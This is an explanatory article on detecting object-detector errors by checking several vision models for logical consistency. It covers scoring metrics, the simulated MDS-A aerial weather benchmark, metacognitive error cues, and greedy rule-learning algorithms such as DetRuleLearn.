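# Detecting the errors of vision models by checking several of them for logical consistency

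## Vision models outside their training conditions

Object detectors are models that find the objects in an image and name the class of each one. They learn from images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled its class. Detectors work well on new images that resemble the training images but make more mistakes on images that differ from them. For example, a detector trained on images from clear days may miss cars in fog or label a snow-covered van as a building. Without labelled images from the new setting, these mistakes are hard to count and even harder to correct.

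One response is to run several detectors on the same image and check whether their outputs can all be true at once. Most of the work on this comes from a group around Paulo Shakarian at Syracuse University and Gerardo Simari at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Argentina, with funding from the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The group learns logical rules about when each detector errs, then reasons over the detectors' combined output to decide which predictions to keep.

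### Outputs, matching and scores

A detector returns a list of detections for each image, and the length of the list varies from image to image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors under changing conditions, represents the output for an image x as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a bounding box, c is a class label and s is a confidence score. Whoever deploys the detector normally sets a confidence threshold and discards every detection below it. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed objects.

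A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so scoring needs a rule for how close it must be. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. For example, two squares of 10 by 10 units, one shifted sideways from the other by 2 units, share 80 square units and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

The IoU threshold matters a good deal, and the two main papers on the method set it differently. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, match a detection to a real object only if the IoU exceeds 0.9, which is so strict that a box shifted sideways by a tenth of its width fails. If no detection matches a real object this closely, they use the leftover box from any detector that overlaps it most. Leiva, Ma and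 colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, require only 0.5. When one detector has several candidate boxes for an object, they keep the one with the highest overlap regardless of its class, so that the matching preserves disagreements about class.

Both procedures use the true boxes to decide which detections refer to the same object. A deployed system has no true boxes, so it would have to group detections by their overlap with one another, which neither experiment tests.

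After matching, scoring is a matter of counting. Suppose an image contains 10 real objects and a detector draws 8 boxes. Six of them match an object and carry the right label, one matches an object but carries the wrong label, and one surrounds empty ground. There are then 6 true positives and 2 false positives. Four objects have no correct detection, so there are 4 false negatives. (The mislabelled box hurts twice, once as a false positive and once because its object still counts as missed.)

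- Precision, the share of predictions that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly, is 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.
- Accuracy, in the sense used here, is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives: 6/12 = 0.50.

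This last figure is also called the Jaccard index. It equals F1/(2 − F1), as Leiva and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, which matches the example (0.67/1.33 = 0.50). Because accuracy computed this way rises and falls with F1, a table that reports both gives no more evidence than a table that reports one.

In the same 2026 paper, the team departed from the plain count by removing "ghost" detections, which are boxes that match no real object, before comparing methods on its main benchmark. This left only labelling errors. In the example above, it deletes the box on empty ground, which raises precision to 6/7, or 0.86, and F1 to 0.71, though the detector has not improved. Removing ghosts also requires the true boxes, and the team lists doing it without them as future work.

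### Distribution shift and novel environments

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Deshmukh and colleagues separate several causes. In covariate shift, the appearance of the images changes, as with fog, a new camera or different light, while the relation between image and label stays the same. The mix of classes may also change, for instance when one city has more pedestrians than another. The context may change if objects appear at another scale, more densely packed, or against unfamiliar backgrounds. In practice these causes tend to occur together.

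Distribution shift can make object detectors fail in a way that plain image classifiers do not. Many detectors first generate candidate regions, then classify them and refine their boxes. If fog prevents a detector from generating a candidate region over a car, improving the later stages cannot recover the car. The survey treats this as a structural limit, which also applies to any method that works on the detectors' finished output. Consistency checking therefore cannot recover an object that every detector missed.

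How much a vision model's performance drops outside its training conditions depends heavily on what has changed. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three models that detect people on drone footage of staged rescues, with synthetic disaster conditions applied. The models lost at most 11% of their recall under rain but all of it under low light, so testing them only in rain would not have revealed the failure.

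The work on consistency checking concentrates on the hardest version of the problem, called deployment in a novel environment, where conditions differ from training and no labelled data from the new setting exists. Leiva and colleagues give two examples in the 2025 paper. An emergency team may use detectors to examine a disaster area that no longer looks like the region in the training images, and an aid organisation may work in a remote place where nobody has collected training data. Much of the research on adapting detectors addresses a milder case, in which unlabelled images from the target setting are available before deployment. Users cannot compute any of the scores above in a novel environment, because each score requires the true boxes and labels.

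### Retraining, adaptation and confidence

Retraining can work well when developers know what conditions a model will face. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reviews methods that retrain a detector for bad weather. One of them raised mean average precision, a summary score taken over all confidence thresholds, from 23.4 to 42.3 on street scenes with artificial fog. But each method prepares a detector for one particular shift in conditions, so a team cannot prepare this way if it does not know whether it will meet fog, dust or both. A team responding to a disaster also has no time to label new images.

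Self-training tries to do without labels by treating the detector's own confident predictions in the new setting as true. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that this can create a feedback loop. A detector that systematically mistakes background for a common class produces confident false labels, training on those labels strengthens the mistake, and the next round accepts more false labels. Safeguards such as a slowly changing "teacher" copy of the model slow this drift but do not provide outside correction.

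Test-time adaptation updates the model's parameters while it is in use, typically by pushing it towards more decisive predictions. This improves accuracy on average. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, tested an image classifier on a mixture of 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather. Accuracy was 55.5% without adaptation and 67.2% with their method, which still misclassified about a third of the images. The accuracy of a strong earlier method fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when corruptions arrived mixed instead of one kind at a time. The team attributes this drop to conflicting updates, since a parameter change that suits one corruption only partly suits another.

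Adaptation can also make a model worse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reproduces three methods on a standard set of small corrupted images and identifies a small but consistent group of mild corruptions under which all three did worse than the unadapted model. Accuracy did not collapse over the length of stream tested in that study. It did collapse on the much longer streams in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), falling below that of the original model, but keeping the teacher's weights fixed prevented this. In a novel environment, nobody on site has the labels to tell a helpful update from a harmful one. Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, and Deshmukh and colleagues describe test-time adaptation as barely explored for detection. Adaptation can also be combined with consistency checking by including an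 adapted model as one more detector in the group.

That leaves the confidence score, which comes with every detection. If scores were calibrated, so that detections with a score of 0.8 were correct about 80% of the time, a user could discard the doubtful ones. Scores tend to lose this calibration when the inputs differ from the training data. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which studies detectors of three-dimensional boxes for driving, points out that the standard corrections are fitted on data like the training data and apply the same adjustment to every input, so they fail when the inputs change. Its own correction also measures how unfamiliar each detection's internal features are, and it does better under shift than the standard ones. Because it only improves the scores of boxes the detector has drawn, it cannot recover objects the detector missed.

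Taylor and colleagues set a confidence threshold on clear daytime images so that YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects with the same threshold. New thresholds, set separately for the night conditions, brought the miss rate back to 20% or less but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Setting them also required labelled night images, and labelled images from a novel environment are by definition unavailable.

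### The MDS-A benchmark

To study the problem in a controlled way, researchers need images in which only the conditions change and the true labels are known. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built such a collection in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, called MDS-A (A for "Aerial"). Most of the evidence on consistency checking comes from it. They used AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars, to fly a virtual drone over a city and take pictures straight down from random positions. The simulator has adjustable settings for rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. Each object in the pictures belongs to exactly one of four classes: pedestrian, vehicle, nature or construction.

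Each of the six training sets has 1,000 images and roughly 11,000 to 13,000 labelled boxes. In five of them, one weather effect is strong and the other four are weak. The sixth has no weather effects. Each training set also has 100 images of the same kind held back for testing. Three larger test sets of 1,000 images each mix the effects, so several can be strong at once.

The team then trained six DETR detectors (DETR is a transformer-based design), one on each training set, and deliberately excluded the others' weather at full strength from each detector's training. The table gives the F1 scores that Ngu and colleagues report for the detectors before any filtering.

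| Detector trained on | Its own weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The detectors score between 0.67 and 0.73 in the conditions they were trained on, but only between 0.15 and 0.57 on the mixed sets. The detector trained without weather does worst on all three mixed sets, probably because it was the only one trained without even a weak version of the effects. On the second set, the scores fall mainly because recall drops. The five weather-trained detectors still have a precision of 0.40 to 0.46, but they find and correctly label only about a quarter of the objects, compared with 62% to 70% in the weather they were trained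 on.

Leiva and colleagues added 12 test sets to the original three for the 2025 paper, making 15. The new sets are named for how many weather effects share the same intensity: UM for one, BM for two, MM for most and AM for all, with HUM for a single effect at high intensity. The AM sets are the hardest. The best single detector reached an F1 of only 0.18 and 0.23 on the two AM sets, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 on the three UM sets. Even these figures are slightly optimistic for a real deployment, because identifying the best of the six detectors requires labels.

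For the 2026 paper, the group trained six new detectors with a different architecture on the same weather conditions. The best single new detector averages 0.55 over the 15 test sets, compared with 0.42 for the best older one. The looser box matching and the removal of ghost detections make it hard to say how much of that gain is real.

MDS-A is a limited stand-in for the real world. It simulates one city with rendered weather, and its five effects do not include darkness, the condition under which recall collapsed in *AegisBench*. It does, however, provide six detectors with different training histories for the same scene, which is the starting point for consistency checking. Suppose the fog detector and the dust detector both draw a box around one object, but the first labels it a vehicle and the second labels it a pedestrian. Because the classes exclude each other, at least one label is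 wrong. This conclusion requires no ground truth, provided that both boxes cover the same object. The contradiction does not show which label is wrong, both may be false, and detectors that make the same mistake will not contradict each other. Still, it is evidence of error from an unlabelled image, and it can be combined with error detection rules learned beforehand from each detector's own training data. Leiva and colleagues hypothesize that checking several detectors against each other in this way can recover some of the correct detections lost when a filter works on one detector alone.

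## Metacognition: systems that monitor their own errors

Shakarian's group presents its work on detectors as a form of metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. The group's rules about when a detector errs depend on cues, which it calls "metacognitive conditions". These are checkable conditions that suggest a prediction is wrong. Psychologists studied such cues in people long before engineers used them in software.

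### Object level and meta level

Proust's article *Metacognition* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the research to 1965, when Josef Hart showed that people who cannot recall something can still judge fairly reliably whether they will remember it later. John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s.

Engineers usually borrow the framework of Nelson and Narens (1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as learning or perceiving, and the meta level holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, information about how the task is going flows up to the meta level. In control, the meta level changes what the object level does. For example, a student who notices that he has not memorized a foreign word is monitoring, and if he therefore studies it for another minute, he is exercising control.

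Monitoring often begins with a quick cue. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), a survey for the AAAI conference, gives the example of the feeling of rightness, an unexplained intuition about whether an answer is correct. A weak feeling of rightness can trigger slower, more deliberate reasoning. Someone who waves to a friend across the street may sense that something is off, look again and see a stranger. The cue takes almost no effort and prompts the second look, though it does not identify the stranger.

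Such cues can also mislead people. Proust explains that when people reason in a hurry, an answer that comes easily seems correct even if they have overlooked something. There is also evidence that confidence follows consensus more closely than truth. When people choose between two answers, they tend to be more confident in the one most others choose, whether or not it is correct.

### Four kinds of cue

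Shakarian sorts engineered cues into four kinds. The most direct is a second model that predicts the first one's errors. *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, called neural attention for symbolic reasoning (NASR). A neural network proposes a complete grid from a picture of an unfinished Sudoku. A second network, the mask predictor, deletes the digits that look wrong. A symbolic solver, which applies the rules of Sudoku exactly, then fills the gaps.

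The mask predictor learns from faulty grids generated for this purpose. The solver can often restore a correct digit that the predictor deletes, but it has to build the rest of the grid around any wrong digit that the predictor leaves in place. The benefit also depends on how many of the errors the rules can correct. On a second task, naming the relation between two objects in a photograph, NASR fixed most of the errors that its rules could correct, but the overall improvement was only 1% to 2%. An error predictor is also a trained model, so a change in conditions that causes a detector to make errors may make its error predictor less reliable too.

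The network that produces an answer can also flag possible errors in it, without help from a separate network. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) describes a Sudoku solver whose network marks the doubtful parts of its own answer, so the slow symbolic search has to examine only those parts.

Another approach is to train alternative models for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Shakarian cites a system that Lee and colleagues (2024) built to predict jumps in metal prices. They trained many additional models of different designs on the same data, then learned which models' disagreement with the main one indicated an error. This approach requires the extra models and enough labelled examples to learn which disagreements matter. It fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is a particular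 risk when they are trained on the same data. In the keynote lecture *Artificial Metacognition* (2026), Shakarian places the group's work on detectors in this category, except that no detector is the main one.

Critique models, which are common in work on language models, read another model's output and comment on what seems wrong. Their comments can also guide a revision. Critic-V learned from degraded versions of reasoning by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A critique model needs training examples of bad reasoning, and artificial examples may not resemble the mistakes that occur in use. A mistaken comment can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Critique suits detectors less well because they output a box, a label and a score, which contain no reasoning to criticise.

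Finally, a system can check whether a model's output is consistent. Kricheli and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that give an image both broad and narrow labels, and used training data to learn which combinations of labels indicate an error. If a classifier labels one animal both "sparrow" and "mammal", at least one label must be wrong. The check requires an output with several related parts, and rules that are either hand-written or learned. It cannot catch an error that fits the rules, such as a bat labelled "sparrow" and "bird". A single label on a single box cannot contradict anything, which is one reason to run several detectors.

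### Estimating error rates without labels

These cues usually depend on labelled data or hand-written rules. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) shows that a monitor can sometimes learn about a detector without either. The system uses only the detector's output and the camera's position and direction to estimate how often the detector misses objects of each class and how often it hallucinates them, meaning that it reports objects that are not there.

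This is possible because MetaCOG assumes object permanence, meaning that the objects in a room do not appear or vanish between pictures. It also assumes that they stay still and that no two occupy the same place. Suppose a camera moves around a room and takes 20 pictures that all include the same corner. If the detector reports a chair in that corner in 18 pictures, the chair is probably there and the detector missed it twice. If it reports an umbrella there in only one picture, the umbrella is probably a hallucination. Counting these misses and hallucinations over many rooms gives the detector's error rates.

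MetaCOG uses Bayesian inference to estimate the contents of the rooms and the detector's error rates together, because each estimate depends on the other. How much to trust a single sighting of an umbrella depends on how often the detector hallucinates umbrellas, which MetaCOG can learn only by inferring which umbrellas are real. For each class c, it models the number of hallucinations per picture as a Poisson distribution with mean λ_c and estimates the probability p_c of detecting an object that is in view, so the miss rate is 1 − p_c. MetaCOG starts with vague estimates and updates them after each room.

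Berke and colleagues tested MetaCOG with three standard detectors on rendered rooms containing up to three objects. The inferred error rates correlated with the true ones at 0.88, and the mean squared error of the estimates fell by about 95% within 20 rooms. To check whether learning the rates mattered, they also ran a version that kept its initial error-rate estimates. The table gives accuracy on the test rooms, calculated like the Jaccard index but with a looser match that only requires a detection's center to fall inside the true box.

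| Detector | Detector alone | MetaCOG with fixed guesses | MetaCOG with learned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With Faster R-CNN, the monitor with fixed error rates did worse than the detector alone because it rejected many correct detections. Its rates were set to an average of one hallucination per class per picture, but the true figure was below 0.05 for every class. With DETR, learning the rates added almost nothing, perhaps because the initial guesses already suited it.

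MetaCOG treats hallucinations as independent, so if the detector reports a nonexistent chair from every angle, MetaCOG will count the chair as real. It also needs repeated views of a scene, but the MDS-A benchmark consists of single pictures taken from random positions. If several detectors make different mistakes, running them all on one picture partly replaces repeated views, because it also gives several readings of the same objects.

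### Judging a cue by the whole system

A cue can detect errors accurately and still not improve the final result. In some classification problems, for instance, the system has no better label to replace the one it rejects. Shakarian therefore argues for judging a cue by the performance of the whole system. In his example, a system reaches an accuracy of 0.877 on its task even though its cues have a precision of only 0.488.

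*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns algebra word problems into equations. Phi-3, a small language model, answers each problem ten times. Learned rules flag an answer if, for example, the equations are unusually complex or the ten attempts differ widely. A separate check flags equations that have no solution. The system sends flagged problems to GPT-4o, a much stronger model, with a note on what looks wrong.

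The precision is 0.488, so slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms. They do little damage because GPT-4o usually gets the problem right as well. In a run with a different setting, 92.5% of the wrongly flagged answers were still correct after GPT-4o revised them.

The team also found that using only the rules about the complexity of the equations raised precision to 0.761 and cut the share of problems sent to GPT-4o from 38% to 20%, while accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 86.0%. The precision of the cue alone can't determine which version is better, because that also depends on the price of a query to GPT-4o. This supports Shakarian's argument.

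The system costs less than always using GPT-4o, but its accuracy of 87.7% is below the 91.6% that GPT-4o achieves alone. Phi-3 alone achieves 75.2%, and sending a random 38% of the problems to GPT-4o would raise that to about 81%, so the cues do contribute. Better error detection would still help, since a perfect cue, which flagged all the wrong answers and nothing else, would have raised accuracy to 93.4% while sending only a quarter of the problems to GPT-4o.

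The example also requires a stronger model to call, which a team using detectors in a novel environment may not have. If a system deletes whatever it flags, a precision below 0.5 means it deletes more correct predictions than wrong ones.

### The case for metacognitive AI

Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML with Shakarian among its authors, argue that metacognition should be a general design principle for AI. They want systems to monitor their own uncertainty and spend more computation where an input is difficult or a mistake would be costly. They express this as a quantity to minimise:

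average over inputs of (loss + α × cost) + β × complexity of the controller

The loss measures mistakes on the task, and the cost measures the resources that the system uses on each input. The controller chooses how to handle each input, for example by selecting a small or a large model. α weights resource use, and β weights the controller's own overhead. A system without a controller handles every input the same way and avoids this overhead, so adding a controller is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the overhead. The paper does not establish when this is the case.

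The team answers three objections. The first is that computing power will keep getting cheaper, so there is little point in rationing it. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make systems more robust at any scale, and that efficiency also matters for access to AI and for the environment. The second is that a system can generate several answers and verify them afterwards. They reply that this takes more computation and is often infeasible when decisions are urgent or safety is at stake, whereas a controller can direct computation in advance. The third is that AI systems already do much of this under other names, for example in networks that stop early on easy inputs. The team largely accepts this but argues that the separate efforts lack a common theory.

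The reply about verification raises a problem for consistency checking. The method of Leiva and colleagues, which Chuprov and colleagues cite as a notable use of metacognitive cues, runs every detector on every image and then corrects the results. It uses extra computation to gain accuracy and does not decide in advance which images need it.

Chuprov and colleagues also concede that in systems such as NASR, the model that triggers a correction can itself be wrong. They note that human metacognition fails too, and call for research on how such failures affect the whole system. Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and bias, which is a general tendency towards high or low confidence. This distinction is useful for cues too. If a cue raises too many flags, it may need only a stricter threshold, but a cue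 that cannot separate correct predictions from wrong ones needs replacing. Without labels, users in a novel environment cannot easily tell which problem they have.

### What the psychological vocabulary adds

In *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) describe an ordinary AI system as a function, y = f(x), and a metacognitive system as one with an additional function g, which might explain the output of f, detect its errors, or choose between f and another model. This definition is broad enough that it could include a simple confidence threshold.

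The case study by Chuprov and colleagues has the same problem. It concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Four of the 20 participants trained on false labels, and the server had to exclude them. The best method excluded outliers, with a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations. Calling this metacognition does not change how it works. Psychologists also disagree about what the term covers. Proust reports the objection that if unconscious feedback counts as metacognition, keeping one's balance might count too.

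"Self-monitoring" is also a loose name for consistency checking, because a separate program checks the detectors' outputs. "Error prediction" would describe this part of the method just as well.

The distinction between monitoring and control is more useful, because it separates finding a likely error from deciding what to do about it. Chuprov and colleagues observe that most research on metacognitive AI has focused more on detecting errors than on using the resulting error flags. A system that uses several detectors can delete every flagged prediction or, as in the method of Leiva and colleagues, weigh the flags on all the detectors' predictions together before accepting any.

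## Learning rules that flag one model's errors

Shakarian's group learns error detection rules separately for each model, using an algorithm that compares the model's predictions on labelled data with the true labels. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rules for a different task, recognising from a GPS track how a person was travelling. The group later applied them to images with few changes.

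### The form of a rule

An error detection rule for class i has this form:

error(ω) ← pred_i(ω) ∧ (cue_1(ω) ∨ cue_2(ω) ∨ … ∨ cue_k(ω))

Here ω is an object, and pred_i(ω) is true if the model gives that object the label i. Each cue is either true or false for the object. The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". For example, a rule might flag an error if the detector labels an object a pedestrian and the object's box either lies off the street or has an unusual size. A single true cue is enough to trigger the rule, and the system then treats the label as unknown.

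Each class has its own rule because a cue can matter for one class and not for another. A box away from the street is suspicious for a pedestrian but normal for a tree. The rules use the model's output, not its weights, so they work even for a pre-trained model that its users cannot modify. The rules are written as logic but describe statistical regularities, so some of the predictions they flag are correct.

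Xi and colleagues also learn correction rules, which give a flagged prediction a new label. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels each car with its make and country. If the model labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", a detection rule flags "Toyota" and a correction rule replaces it with "Dodge".

Correcting labels is harder than detecting errors. Suppose a cue is present on 100 tracks that a model labels "bus", of which 40 are buses, 35 are cars and 25 are bicycles. Flagging them makes sense because 60 of the labels are wrong, but relabelling them all as cars would leave 65 wrong. Shakarian and colleagues prove more generally that relabelling lowers the precision of the new class if the new label is correct for a smaller share of the flagged objects than of the objects the model already assigns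 to that class. Leiva and colleagues use only detection rules in their work on several detectors.

### Where cues come from

Many cues come from knowledge of the scene. For aerial images, Leiva and colleagues mention a pedestrian's bounding box whose center lies off the street and a box whose area is far from the average for its class. Ngu and colleagues check whether the colors inside a box are green and whether a pedestrian's box overlaps a vehicle's. For GPS tracks, Xi and colleagues check whether the speed exceeds a threshold taken from the training data.

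Labels at another level of a hierarchy and the outputs of other models can also be cues, as in the sparrow and metal-price examples above. The other models may include classifiers trained to recognise a single class. For example, if the main model labels a track "bus" but a separate train classifier also detects a train, the "bus" label may be wrong. Such cues need no knowledge of streets or speeds, but they take more computation. Chuprov and colleagues argue that a system should be able to produce its cues in near-constant time, so that monitoring adds little overhead. A speed threshold easily meets this standard, but running one extra classifier per class may not.

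People design the candidate cues, and an algorithm selects among them. They don't need to know in advance which candidates will work, but the algorithm cannot find a cue that nobody proposed. Yang and colleagues list this dependence on experts as a limitation of their system for algebra problems, especially when a task's typical errors are hard to describe.

In the 2026 paper, Leiva and colleagues raise two further objections to hand-designed cues. The cues may require information that a new environment does not provide, such as a map showing which parts of the image are street. They are also the same for every model, so they do not capture where a particular model is unreliable.

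### Support and confidence

A cue's support for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class on which the cue is present. Its confidence is the share of the predictions with the cue that are wrong. This confidence is unrelated to the confidence score that a detector attaches to a box. Xi and colleagues also define support over all samples, but the version for a single class matters here.

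Suppose a detector labels 200 objects as vehicles, 140 correctly and 60 wrongly, and the images contain 200 real vehicles. Its precision and recall for vehicles are then both 0.70. The table shows three invented cues.

| Cue | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual box size | 30 | 6 | 18% | 83% |
| Overlap with a pedestrian's box | 18 | 3 | 10.5% | 86% |
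| Another model disagrees | 40 | 25 | 32.5% | 62% |

A useful cue needs both high support and high confidence. If a cue is always right but appears on only two predictions, it hardly changes the result. A cue present on every prediction has a confidence of 30% here, which is the detector's error rate for vehicles, so it does not separate errors from correct predictions.

### How DetRuleLearn selects cues

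Xi and colleagues' algorithm, DetRuleLearn, looks for the set of cues that flags the most errors without reducing recall by more than the recall limit ε. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It calculates how many correct predictions the rule may flag. In the paper, this number is ε × N × P / R, where N is the number of predictions of the class, P is the precision and R is the recall. N × P is the number of correct predictions, and dividing by R gives the number of real objects of the class. The limit is therefore simply ε times the number of real objects.
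2. It discards every cue that would exceed this limit on its own.
3. From the remaining cues, it adds the one that brings the total number of flagged errors highest.
4. It discards any cue that would now exceed the limit together with the cues already chosen, and returns to step 3. It stops when no cue is left.

In the example, if ε is 0.05, the rule may flag at most 0.05 × 200 = 10 correct predictions. The cue based on another model's disagreement flags 25 correct predictions, so the algorithm discards it, although it catches the most errors. Of the other two cues, unusual box size catches more errors (30 against 18), so the algorithm adds it to the rule first.

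Suppose that, of the 18 errors and 3 correct predictions that the pedestrian cue flags, 10 errors and 1 correct prediction also have an unusual box size. Adding the pedestrian cue to the rule then brings the totals to 38 errors and 8 correct predictions, which is still within the limit. The finished rule flags a vehicle if its box has an unusual size or overlaps a pedestrian's. If the system deletes everything the rule flags, 154 predictions remain, of which 132 are correct. Precision rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and recall falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

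The selection step is flawed because it counts only the errors that a cue catches and ignores how many correct predictions the cue flags, as long as the total stays within the limit. The algorithm stops only when no remaining cue fits within that limit, so it can even add a cue that catches no new errors and deletes one more correct prediction.

### Why a greedy search works

DetRuleLearn is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it always takes the best next step without planning ahead. Trying every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since 30 candidates have more than a billion combinations. DetRuleLearn works through the same 30 one at a time, which takes at most 465 comparisons.

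The number of errors flagged is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Adding a cue to a set never catches more new errors than adding it to a subset of that set. In the example, the pedestrian cue catches 18 errors on its own but only 8 new ones after the algorithm has chosen box size. A greedy search can go badly wrong if some cues are useful only in combination, but that cannot happen here because a cue that adds little now will never add more later.

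The greedy search still does not always find the best set of cues. Suppose the limit is 10 correct predictions, and one cue catches 30 errors but uses the whole limit. Two other cues each catch 25 errors, with no overlap, and use half the limit. The search picks the first cue and has to stop, although the other two together would have caught 50 errors. Xi and colleagues rely on a known mathematical bound on how far such a search can fall short of the best set. The bound applies only to the data from which the algorithm learns the rules, so the same cues may not work on new images.

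### A variant that maximises error F1

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, object that DetRuleLearn aims to improve the model's precision, which is not the same as detecting errors well. They propose maximising the F1 of error detection instead. For this measure, a flag on a wrong prediction counts as a success. Error precision is the share of flags that are right, error recall is the share of the model's errors that the rule flags, and error F1 is their harmonic mean:

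error F1 = 2 × errors flagged / (all predictions flagged + all errors made)

The number of errors flagged and the total number of predictions flagged are both submodular. The number of errors the model made is fixed, so maximising error F1 means maximising a ratio of two submodular functions. A greedy algorithm can do this approximately too. At each step, it picks the cue that adds the fewest extra flags for each extra error it catches. It continues until no cue catches another error, then keeps whichever of the sets it has built has the highest error F1.

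In the vehicle example, this algorithm starts with the pedestrian cue, which flags 21 predictions, 18 of them errors. It then adds box size, which gives an error F1 of 0.72. Suppose that after adding the other model's disagreement, the three cues together flag 54 errors and 28 correct predictions. Error F1 rises to 0.76, so the algorithm keeps all three cues.

This rule is better at detecting errors but worse for a system that deletes every flagged prediction. Recall would fall to 0.56, and the detector's own F1 would be 0.70, the same as without any rule, compared with 0.75 with DetRuleLearn's rule. The F1 variant therefore makes more sense for a system that uses flags as evidence, or for understanding the model's errors. DetRuleLearn is better for deleting flagged predictions because ε directly limits the loss of recall.

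### Early results on GPS tracks

Xi and colleagues built their system for a program that models normal human movement, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Their classifiers sort GPS tracks into walking, cycling, bus, car and train. Earlier studies had often put parts of the same journey into both the training and the test data, which makes the task look easier than it is. Xi and colleagues avoided splitting journeys this way. They learned the rules from the same data they used to train the classifiers.

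The table shows how well the detection rules found errors and how much detection and correction together changed the overall accuracy. CNN is a convolutional network, and LRCN, then the leading method, adds a component that processes sequences.

| Classifier | Error precision | Error recall | Error F1 | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
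| LRCN | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| LRCN with attention | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 |

The CNN had the best error detection, but its accuracy did not improve because the system had no better labels to replace the wrong ones. Deleting the flagged predictions would have been far more useful, since almost all the remaining predictions would have been correct. The later results on images are much weaker.

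### Results on images

Kricheli and colleagues tested their variant on classifiers that give each image a broad label, such as "tank", and a narrow one, such as "T-72". They used a new collection of 9,444 images of military vehicles and subsets of the standard collections ImageNet and OpenImages. The cues were the label at the other level, the predictions of weaker models, and classifiers for single classes. For comparison, the team trained a neural network of the same design as the main model to predict the main model's errors. The table gives the error F1, where an image counts as an error if either label is wrong.

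| Images | Neural error predictor | DetRuleLearn | F1 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.18% | 82.62% | 83.17% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 68.96% | 72.78% | 77.78% |
| OpenImages (36 classes) | 63.65% | 46.46% | 65.83% |

The F1 variant did best on all three, though its lead over DetRuleLearn on military vehicles is tiny. The comparison with the neural network is not quite even, because the rules could use the outputs of several additional models while the network had only the image. Part of the rules' advantage may therefore come from the extra models rather than the rules themselves.

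The scores also depend on how often the main model is wrong. On OpenImages, it gave the wrong narrow label to 42% of the images. Flagging every image would therefore have given an error F1 of at least 59%, not far below the learned rules' 65.83%. On ImageNet, where only 14% of the narrow labels were wrong, flagging every image would have scored much lower, so the rules' 77.78% is a far stronger result.

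### Turning rules into constraints

Some of the learned rules also describe how the classes fit together. If a rule flags "tank" whenever the narrow label names a rocket launcher, it implies that no rocket launcher is a tank. Kricheli and colleagues collected such rules and compared them with the true hierarchy, which the algorithm had not seen. The rules recovered most of the hierarchy's constraints. To test robustness, the researchers removed some narrow classes from the training labels and gave the affected images wrong labels from the remaining classes. Recovery got worse gradually as they removed more classes.

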